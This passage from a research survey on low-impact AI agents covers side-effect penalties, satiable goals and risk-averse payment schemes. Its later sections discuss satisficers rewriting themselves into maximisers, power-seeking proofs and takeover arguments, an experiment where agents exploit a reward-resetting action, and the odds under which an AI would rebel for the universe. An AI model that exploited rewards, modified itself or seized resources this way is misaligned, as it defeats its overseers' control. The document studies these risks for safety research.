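| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Continue the resident's apple harvest | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
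| Put a battery in the train, when the reward mentions the train | Pass | Only at a low penalty weight | Only at a low penalty weight | Pass |
| Put a battery in the train, when the reward omits it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase that the resident never passed | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The battery tests show the advantage of inferring preferences over penalising impact. Relative reachability penalises using up a battery because this is irreversible, but the robot could infer from a missing battery and a running train that the resident wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that the resident disliked batteries, because both explanations fit the evidence almost equally well.

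In the last test, the resident had no reason to go near the vase, so a robot that knew where the resident had started could not infer anything from the vase being intact. When the robot did not know the starting point, it considered routes the resident might have taken past the vase, and learned to avoid it. The same problem arises on a larger scale with oxygen. People need it in the air, but their actions did not put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it there.

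The algorithm also needs hand-chosen features and a complete model of the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with neural networks that learn the features and simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the new algorithm reproduced a specific skill when given a single state from someone performing it.

### Asking people and learning from their feedback

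An agent can also ask which changes people allow. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a trustworthy agent should change only the features that its user has explicitly permitted it to change. An agent that asked about every feature would be tiresome, so they developed a way to choose questions by minimax regret. Regret is the value the agent loses because it asked one question and not another, and the agent picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. In general form, it picks the question q that minimises

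max over c of [V\*(c) − V(q, c)]

where c is a possible set of permitted changes, V\*(c) is the best return available to an agent that knows c, and V(q, c) is the return after asking only q.

Suppose the parcel robot can take 2 steps and dirty a rug, 3 steps and move a chair, or 4 steps and change nothing. At γ = 0.95 these routes have returns of 0.9025, 0.857 and 0.8145. If the robot may ask whether one of the two changes is allowed, it should ask about the rug, because that gives the smaller worst-case regret. The worst case is then a regret of 0.043, when the answer is no but moving the chair would have been allowed. Asking about the chair has a worst-case regret of 0.088, when the answer is no but dirtying the rug would have been allowed.

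In experiments, this method was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best earlier rule of thumb. A 2020 follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the agent knows of no safe plan. Their algorithm is designed to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

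An agent can ask only about features that it represents. If its model of the room has no entry for the rug's cleanliness, it cannot know that there is anything to ask. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, address side effects that designers fail to identify in advance. Their agent learns a penalty function from human feedback or from its own exploration after people have put it to work. It then chooses the policy π with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among those that do the task almost as well as possible:

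minimise V_side(π), subject to V_task(π) ≥ V\*_task − δ

The slack, δ, is how much task performance the designer is willing to give up. The original parcel robot loses 0.088 in task performance by avoiding the vase, so it takes the longer route when the slack is 0.1 and breaks the vase when the slack is 0.05.

Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the method reduced side effects, but that different forms of feedback biased what the agent learned in different ways. For example, a demonstration covers only the situations that the demonstrator enters, so the agent must guess about the rest. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds the option of changing the agent's surroundings. Someone might, for instance, roll up the rug before the agent pushes a box across the room. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024)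 extends the use of feedback and slack to groups of agents. In two simulated settings, agents that coordinated caused fewer side effects than agents that did not.

Human judgement can also complement a general impact measure. Arbital suggests that even a measure that can't distinguish good effects from bad could rank a plan's effects by size. People could then review the largest ones and judge which are good or bad, provided that the measure doesn't miss any large effects.

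### Counting other agents' future returns

Many side effects matter because they harm someone else. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore give an agent some of the reward that others can expect to earn after it has finished. On its last step, which leads to the final state s′, the agent receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, and each V is a value function that gives the return someone else could expect from s′. P(V) is the probability that this value function is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's returns, respectively. Before the last step, the agent receives only α₁ · r₁. Unlike AUP and the future-tasks bonus, this formula can account for abilities that other people have and the agent lacks.

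The researchers tested a version in which two agents act at the same time and the first receives a share α₂ of the second's reward. Each must fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. An agent is penalised 1 point for every step and 100 points if it can't finish.

| α₂, with α₁ = 1 | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
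|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so a coefficient slightly above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so a coefficient above 1 would make the first agent wait but only shift the loss from one agent to the other.

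A large coefficient can also harm third parties. In another example, an agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The agent goes round the garden if it applies a coefficient of 1 to the owner's losses. If the coefficient is 10, it also spends 50 on a fence, which forces another agent it cares about to take the longer path too.

The formula rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. Alamdari and colleagues also consider counting only losses, by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of the starting state. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent that maximises the average return moves the doll closer to most of the others, and an agent that maximises the worst return moves it closer to whoever is furthest away. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it is,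 because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

The method has several weaknesses. If others' expected returns are negative, the agent may avoid finishing so that it never has to count them. The researchers prove that this does not happen if γ = 1, the agent receives a negative reward at every step, and it can always finish. They do not say how to obtain realistic value functions for other people, or how to compare rewards that people measure on different scales. Someone could also set a negative coefficient to make the agent harm others deliberately.

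Two later papers develop the idea of considerate agents. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies it to serving people whose values differ. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines it with theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and want.

### Setting the penalty weight

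For any penalty, the designer must decide how heavily to weigh it against the task. An obvious procedure is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing through a million reductions and then go straight to dangerous behaviour at the next one.

For example, suppose an agent can do nothing or choose one of two plans:

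| Plan | Task score u | Impact R | u − μR at μ = 3.2 | At μ = 2.9 | At μ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Drastic | 0.87 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |

The agent chooses the modest plan only when μ is between 2.85 and 3. Designers who start with μ at 10 and lower it by 0.4 at a time will try 3.2 and then 2.8, so they will see the agent go straight from doing nothing to carrying out the drastic plan.

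Smaller steps would solve this problem. But if the drastic plan scored 0.96, the agent would not choose the modest one at any μ. The drastic plan would offer 3.2 points of task score per unit of impact, compared with 3 for the modest plan, so it would become worthwhile first as μ fell. As with the thousand paperclips, a bounded reward that is easy to nearly reach helps. For example, if the modest plan scored 0.9 and the drastic one 1, the agent would choose the modest plan at any μ between 0.5 and 9.

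Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry is that any useful act might have a large impact. People may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something, which could affect economic policy or future AI research. If the agent can predict such effects, there may be no penalty weight at which it acts safely. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have lowered the weight too far, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

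The right weight also depends on the units of the penalty and the reward. Lindner and colleagues note that λ often has to convert between the two, for instance between tonnes of waste and units of output. A weight that works for one task may therefore be far too high or too low for another. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight during operation to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, which suits only harms that people can observe and can tolerate occasionally.

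### Hard limits and ranked objectives

A designer can instead set a hard limit on impact and let the agent choose the best plan within it. With a limit of 0.2, the agent in the last example chooses the modest plan even if the drastic one scores 0.96. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can act as a Lagrange multiplier, so a suitable weight gives the same solution as a hard limit. But in this example, no penalty weight μ makes the agent choose the modest plan.

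The limit must apply to each plan, not just to the average impact. Otherwise, the agent could carry out the drastic plan with probability two-thirds and do nothing otherwise. Its average impact would be exactly 0.2 and its average score 0.64, more than twice that of the modest plan. A hard limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce its impact once it is below the limit. The agent would choose a plan with an impact of 0.19 over one with an impact of 0.10 if the first plan scored even slightly higher on the task.

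Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the task reward and the impact penalty as separate objectives. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert observe that low-impact research has typically added them up with fixed weights, while multi-objective research often combines objectives in non-linear ways. One such way is to rank them, so that the agent satisfies the first objective before it considers the second. If low impact comes first with no threshold, the agent does nothing, because doing nothing always has the least impact. The designer therefore has to say how much impact is acceptable, or put the task first and allow some slack:

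| Rule | Choice when the drastic plan scores 0.96 |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight μ | Nothing if μ is above 3.2, drastic if it is below |
| Hard limit of 0.2 on impact | Modest |
| Least impact first, then task score | Nothing |
| Impact of at most 0.2 first, then task score | Modest |
| Task score first, with a slack of 0.1 | Drastic |
| Task score first, with a slack of 0.7 | Modest |

Ranking impact first with a threshold usually gives the same result as a hard limit. They differ when every plan exceeds the limit, as might happen to an agent that takes over a car about to crash. A hard limit then rules out every plan, whereas an agent that ranks impact first can still choose the plan with the least impact. Slack is easier to set because designers can express it in task terms, such as how late a parcel may arrive. However, the agent won't give up more task performance than the slack allows,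 even to prevent a disaster, however severe.

Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested several non-linear ways to combine a task with an impact measure, including a threshold on the safety objective. Their measure is potential-based, which means that it gives each state a number, the potential, and scores a step by how much the potential changes. Naiff and Goel describe a related penalty from 2022 by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, in which the potential is the distance d from the baseline:

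penalty for a step = γ · d(next state) − d(current state)

When the agent adds up these penalties with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel out. An episode of T steps that starts at the baseline has a total penalty of γᵀ · d(final state). An agent that opens a door and closes it again therefore incurs no lasting penalty. But if the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt still has a reason to put it back on the belt.

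## Giving the agent a goal that can be fully met

Penalty weights and limits on impact work against a reward that may keep rising. A designer can instead make the goal itself satiable.

### Three kinds of satiable goal

Suppose an agent makes x paperclips and nine are enough. One option is a capped reward, which stops rising at nine. The agent maximises its expected value:

E[min(x, 9)]

Another is a threshold. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value reaches it:

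E[x] ≥ 9

The third is a homeostatic goal, which keeps a quantity near a set point, as a thermostat does with temperature. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, measure such a goal by the size of the deviation in either direction, with a minus sign. The agent then maximises

E[−|x − 9|]

These goals rank the same plans differently:

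| Plan | Expected paperclips | Threshold of 9 | Capped reward | Homeostatic goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | Accepts | 9 | 0 |
| Ten with a 90% chance, otherwise none | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 | −1.8 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | Accepts | Almost 0 | About −19 |
| A million for certain | 1,000,000 | Accepts | 9 | −999,991 |

The near-impossible gamble comes from a commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011). A satisficer accepts the gamble because the threshold applies only to the average outcome. An agent with the capped reward rejects it but has no reason to prefer nine paperclips to a million, which is a failure only under the homeostatic goal.

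None of the three protects the parcel robot's vase. With a threshold of 0.8, both the short route (0.9025) and the long one (0.8145) are acceptable, so a robot that picks between them at random breaks the vase half the time. With a threshold of 0.85, only the short route is acceptable, so the robot always breaks the vase. The robot's reward is already capped at one parcel, and a set point of one would not favour the long route either.

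### Why a capped reward can still lead to large plans

An agent with a capped reward can always try to become more certain of reaching the cap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI has to prove a mathematical conjecture. One proof would complete the task, but the AI turns the whole planet into computers to raise its probability of finding one.

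The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book on superintelligence, adds in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that the problem can continue after the AI meets its goal. In its example, an AI's only goal is to have a particular car painted red. The AI could spend energy making extra sure that the car is red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

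For example, suppose the paperclip agent receives a reward of 1 if it has made nine paperclips. It is 99 per cent sure that it has, and each time it recounts and corrects any mistake, its remaining doubt halves. The first recount adds 0.005 to its expected reward, the second adds 0.0025, and every later one adds a smaller amount that is still above zero. Without a penalty for recounting, the agent will therefore never stop. With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, it stops after three, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006.

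Roland Pihlakas argues in *Exponentially diminishing returns and conjunctive goals* that diminishing returns solve this problem for an agent that has to make exactly 100 paperclips. They do so only if the agent loses something by checking. An impact penalty could create that loss, as could other goals that compete for the agent's time.

### Whether a satisficer remains one

A satisficer does not need certainty. Armstrong gives the example of one that is content when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, and so has no reason to build more or keep counting. But he argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. His argument rests on an inequality:

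E[u | an agent maximises u] ≥ E[u | an agent satisfices u]

A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected value, whereas a satisficer may choose any option that meets its threshold. A maximiser could carry out the satisficer's plan or a better one, so the satisficer could also meet its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents punish maximisers.

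The inequality shows that a satisficer may find rewriting itself acceptable, not that it prefers to do so. If its existing plan already reaches the threshold, it has no reason to look for another. One commenter, BruceyB, described a case where rewriting is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally, who has a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the offer and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine and meets her threshold.

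Sally has to rewrite herself only because she makes each decision separately. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine, although it would then behave like a maximiser in this game. The problem also disappears if the reward is capped at nine, because ten paperclips then count as nine and Sally expects 8.5 either way. In reply to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said that an agent with such a reward is already a maximiser, but of a bounded function. Such an agent avoids Sally's problem but still has a reason to keep recounting its paperclips.

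A satisficer could also build a maximiser instead of becoming one. A commenter pointed out that a simple way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. The helper may then keep gathering them after the satisficer has what it needs. If the agent must keep its expected value above the threshold after reaching it, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate cannot fall without new information.

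### Armstrong's limited satisficer

A threshold determines which plans are good enough, but not which one the agent chooses. If making ten paperclips is good enough, so is making ten paperclips and killing everyone. A commenter on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) noted that the agent may choose whichever of the two its search finds first.

Armstrong's post tries to define the satisficer people usually have in mind, an agent that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the world. His definition partly concerns its effect on other agents. An agent with a different goal should gain little from trading with the satisficer or changing the satisficer's goal. The satisficer's existence should also make little difference to how well other agents achieve their goals, and give little information about the future. These last conditions resemble the impact measures he and Levinstein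 proposed.

Armstrong adds that the satisficer should not give much help to an agent maximising the same goal, or much resistance to an agent that wants the opposite. An ordinary satisficer fails the second condition. If an opponent pushes the expected value below the threshold, the satisficer may use all its resources to raise it again. Armstrong also suggests a test in which designers give the AI hypothetical destructive powers that it could use without any disadvantage to itself, and see whether it would use them.

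The list is a specification, not a method for building such an agent. A commenter proposed something closer to a method:

minimise n(x), subject to u(x) ≥ u₀

Here x is a plan, u₀ is the threshold, and n measures the plan's effort and its harm to others. To keep a room at the right brightness, this agent would adjust the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. If n counts broken vases, the parcel robot takes the long route at a threshold of 0.8. At 0.85 it still breaks the vase, since no other route meets the threshold. The rule is close to the slack method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, and a threshold of 0.8 amounts to a slack of about 0.10. The vase is safe at 0.8 because n counts broken vases, so the designer again has to decide which changes n should count.

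### Why satisficers can tend to seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives another argument against relying on thresholds. It uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man in which the character either dies at once or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. If these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximiser chooses to survive in four of the six possible orders.

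A satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 5 has the same tendency:

| Value of dying | Values of the two fruits | Maximiser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0, in either order | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 and 0, in either order | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 and 5, in either order | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all six orders | | 67% | 67% |

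Raising or lowering the threshold doesn't change the average, because two of the three outcomes require survival and each outcome takes each value equally often.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if swapping the values of outcomes can redirect its choices from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If n distinct swaps do this for every assignment of values that favours the smaller set, then at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set. They prove that any rule based only on the expected utility of outcomes, including the satisficer in the table, is retargetable in this way. An agent can bring about more outcomes if it has more power, so under most assignments it does at least as well by gaining power first.

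The result counts possible goals and does not give the probability that a designer will choose a bad one, since a designer who wants ten paperclips does not assign values to outcomes at random. The result also requires the agent to be competent enough to reach the outcomes it selects. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. They also say the result does not apply to rules that are not retargetable. It does not automatically apply to an agent that tries low-effort plans first, because that agent's choice depends on more than expected utility. Quantilizers, which pick from the best part of a trusted distribution of actions, use a similar idea.

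### Whether one insatiable preference is enough

An agent may have many goals, only some of which are satiable. If Anyone Builds It argues that one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. If a is what the agent spends on a satiable goal and b what it spends on an insatiable one, its total utility might be

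U = min(a, 1) + w · b

However small w is, as long as it is positive, further resources always increase U.

This is correct for a sum, but an agent that can use more resources will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that making the case for catastrophe requires showing that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, despite their other goals, and not just that power is useful.

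Suppose each factory an agent takes adds 0.001 to its utility through the insatiable goal, but subtracts 0.01 because the agent cares about the factory's owner. The agent will leave the factories alone, but if its concern for owners can never subtract more than 1 in total, the agent gains by taking more than 1,000 factories. Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping". An insatiable preference is therefore especially dangerous when the agent's concern for people is bounded or absent.

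*If Anyone Builds It* predicts an AI indifferent to people, which would have no reason to leave them resources that it could use. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments do not establish misalignment this extreme. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not. This is weak evidence about how an agent would act because, as Turner's thesis points out, an AI can know what people want and still not do it.

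The argument also depends on adding the preferences together. If an agent's utility is instead the smaller of the two terms,

U = min(min(a, 1), w · b)

it can never exceed 1, so one satiable goal makes the whole set satiable. But a satiable goal can still require too much. If Anyone Builds It notes that an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems would still start by extracting resources from the Earth. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI.

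### Combining several goals

A rule that looks only at the worst-performing goal is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum. Smith and colleagues point out that it can be too cautious. If an agent has dozens of goals, almost any action will set back at least one of them, so the agent will usually do nothing. They propose soft maximin, which first transforms each score xᵢ and then adds up the results:

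U = Σ f(cᵢxᵢ)

where cᵢ sets the scale of goal i. One of their transformations, exponential loss aversion, is

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ

It magnifies losses and gives diminishing returns to gains. Another, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion, treats losses in the same way but uses ln(x + 1) for gains. With every scale set to 1, the rules rank four example plans as follows:

| Plan | Task score | Safety score | Plain sum | Maximin | Exponential | Exp-log |
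|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work carefully | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Cause slight harm | 5 | −0.1 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.89 | 1.69 |
| Work recklessly | 10 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −5.39 | −3.99 |

The plain sum favours the reckless plan, and maximin gives the agent no reason to work. With either soft version, the agent accepts slight harm in return for a much better result but rejects the reckless plan.

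Only the exponential version makes the task satiable, because in that version no goal can add more than 1 to the total. The exp-log version has no upper limit, so the reckless plan would become the best of the four again if its task score rose above about 3,200.

Smith and colleagues tested their rules in four gridworlds from Vamplew and colleagues' work on low-impact agents. In one, an agent can take a 10-step route along a corridor or a 6-step route through some doors. The second route takes 8 steps if the agent closes the doors behind it, and the agent loses 10 points for leaving a door open. The exp-log version learned faster than the earlier method, which put a threshold on the safety objective. This is a practical advantage, but it does not by itself make an agent safer.

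Pihlakas's own proposal also combines diminishing returns with several goals that the agent should meet together, or at least trade off. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post gave a reason to expect this to help. The more goals an agent has to meet, the more likely it is that something the designer forgot is connected with one of them, and the harder it becomes to neglect. The reply was that an agent with two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, is no different from an agent with one:

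E[min(u₁ − t₁, u₂ − t₂)] ≥ 0

This combined threshold is stricter than separate thresholds. Suppose both thresholds are 1, and a plan yields either u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0 or the reverse, depending on a coin toss. Each utility averages 1, which meets its own threshold, but one of them always falls short by 1, so the plan fails the combined threshold. A designer who wants the agent to meet both goals at once needs the combined threshold.

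### An agent that can reset its own needs

Pihlakas has also worked with Joel Pyykkö on gridworld tests for homeostatic and bounded goals. Advocates hope such goals will reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether limiting the total reward also prevents an agent from exploiting it.

The agent had three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h grew by a fixed amount g per step and fell when the agent did what relieved it. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up a key or opening a door reduced the matching need by up to 1. The drive D was the sum of the squared needs, and the reward on each step was the amount by which D fell:

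D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The intermediate drives cancel out (the sum telescopes), as the distances do in Griffin and colleagues' potential-based penalty. Since D_T cannot be negative, the total cannot exceed 0.75. For example, if the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.1, the rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.65.

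With discounting, and with the first reward left undiscounted, the total is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the limit of 0.75 still holds.

The agent also received a reward of up to 1 for completing its task, and less if it took longer. In DoorKey, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Metoyer then changed an action that normally did nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action on the first step earns about 0.75, but the limit still applies because a reset can only bring the drive down to zero.

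Each setting had 20 seeds, which are training runs with different random starting points. All used proximal policy optimisation, the learning algorithm from the SafeLife experiments. A seed counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience:

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
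|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, total | | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey with normalisation, an agent with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 seeds. The homeostatic reward therefore helped when needs grew slowly and the agent could not reset them, but it was worse than the task reward alone when the agent could reset them.

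The reward did not make it optimal to abandon the task. An episode in which the agent fails can return at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task at every growth rate used in training, and always found a successful route that returned more than this. With the reset action, the best routes used the reset once or twice before finishing the task and returned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents returned only about 0.7, so they failed because they did not learn a policy that the reward favoured.

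These agents pressed the reset button on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, so they had not learned to press it continuously. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press it on 14 per cent of steps. Overall, these agents' choices remained close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of them.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it would already collect most of the 0.75. The frequent changes in reward from resetting may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

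Charging the agent for each reset restored the task in DoorKey:

| Cost per reset | Seeds solved | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

In a simplified version of the task, the optimal policy stops using the reset when the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent solved the task in every seed, although Metoyer had expected most seeds to remain unsolved. Learning was still slower than without the reset action.

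Some agents exploited the reward even without a reset, by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In DoorKey with normalisation, this happened in none of 20 seeds when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but in 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. This was a bad strategy because the other two needs stayed high. Without normalisation, no agent with the homeostatic reward repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, but all 20 agents did when the reward was a fixed bonus for each event with no limit on the total. A bounded reward may therefore discourage some kinds of exploitation without preventing others.

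*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter because the failed agents acted almost at random. Because of a software fault, the agents also received no reward for opening doors in the first training episode of each of the 16 parallel environments. Metoyer registered predictions in advance and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, but the registration times are self-reported.

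The check on optimal behaviour, done after the experiments, assumed that the agent could see the whole layout, while the agents in the experiments saw only a seven-by-seven area. This difference does not explain the failure, because agents without the reset action solved DoorKey in every seed with the same limited view and slow-growing needs. The agents with the reset action could have followed the same policies, and earned more reward, by never using it.

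## Making additional resources worth less to the agent

A bounded reward limits what an agent can gain from its assigned task, but training may leave the agent with a goal its designers never intended. As a safeguard against such an agent, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers train it to be risk-averse in resources, so that it values each further unit of money, computing power or material less than the one before. It would then choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out badly, people could pay it a modest wage, which it would prefer to a gamble on seizing power.

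### The price of cooperation

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected number of paperclips, and can turn each unit of resources into the same number of them. It believes a rebellion would have a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe. Even if it trusted people completely, they would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. If it saw only a 51 per cent chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 98 per cent.

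Thornley and MacAskill recommend training agents towards a different utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. This applies Smith and colleagues' exponential transformation to wealth, so utility rises from 0 towards a limit of 1.

Suppose α is 0.01, a failed rebellion leaves the agent with nothing, and a successful one brings so much that its utility is practically 1. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If the agent cooperates, it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving a payment x and otherwise gets nothing. It prefers to cooperate when

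0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

e^(−0.01x) < 1/51

x > 100 · ln 51 ≈ 393.18

Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. The sum covers all of the agent's future pay and amounts to about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts the future at 10 per cent a year.

If p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the general condition is

x > (1/α) · ln(p / (p − s))

The payment depends on the gap between the two chances:

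| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Minimum payment at α = 0.01 | At α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $1.02 | About $10,200 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | About $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

An agent with α = 0.000001 hardly seems cautious in everyday decisions, since it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Yet a payment of $3.93 million would keep it from gambling on the universe. That is about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think is much less than a superintelligent agent's work would be worth.

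Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can also steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it, and would lose its pay by doing so:

| α | Utility of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 | Of stealing $10 | Of rebelling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | Rebel |
| 0.01 | 0.5001 | 0.094 | 0.5 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Steal |

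At α = 1, $10 gives the agent almost all the utility it can get from money, so it cares only about which option is most likely to pay something. With these numbers, it prefers stealing once α exceeds about 0.07.

An advantage of this form of risk aversion is that the agent's choices don't depend on its existing wealth. Extra wealth w₀ multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor, e^(−αw₀), so the ranking of the options stays the same. The agent therefore doesn't become bolder as its wages accumulate, and trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing what it already owns. An agent that dislikes a gamble also dislikes any number of independent repetitions of it, so expecting many similar choices gives it no reason to start gambling. Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe looks unwise, but see nothing in the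 preference that would lead an agent to abandon it on reflection.

Risk aversion about resources does not prevent ordinary side effects. It would not stop the parcel robot from breaking the vase, because the short route adds no risk to the robot's resources.

### Paying the agent during training

Some of the proposed training methods are standard. Developers could describe the agent as risk-averse in the documents it learns from, train it to give risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest two methods that pay the agent real money and let it spend the money as it likes, subject to safety checks. They prefer money to points because an agent might learn to be cautious about points but still take risks to get other things it wants, such as paperclips. Because money can buy most things an agent might want, they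 conjecture that training an agent to be cautious about money will also make it cautious about whatever it would buy.

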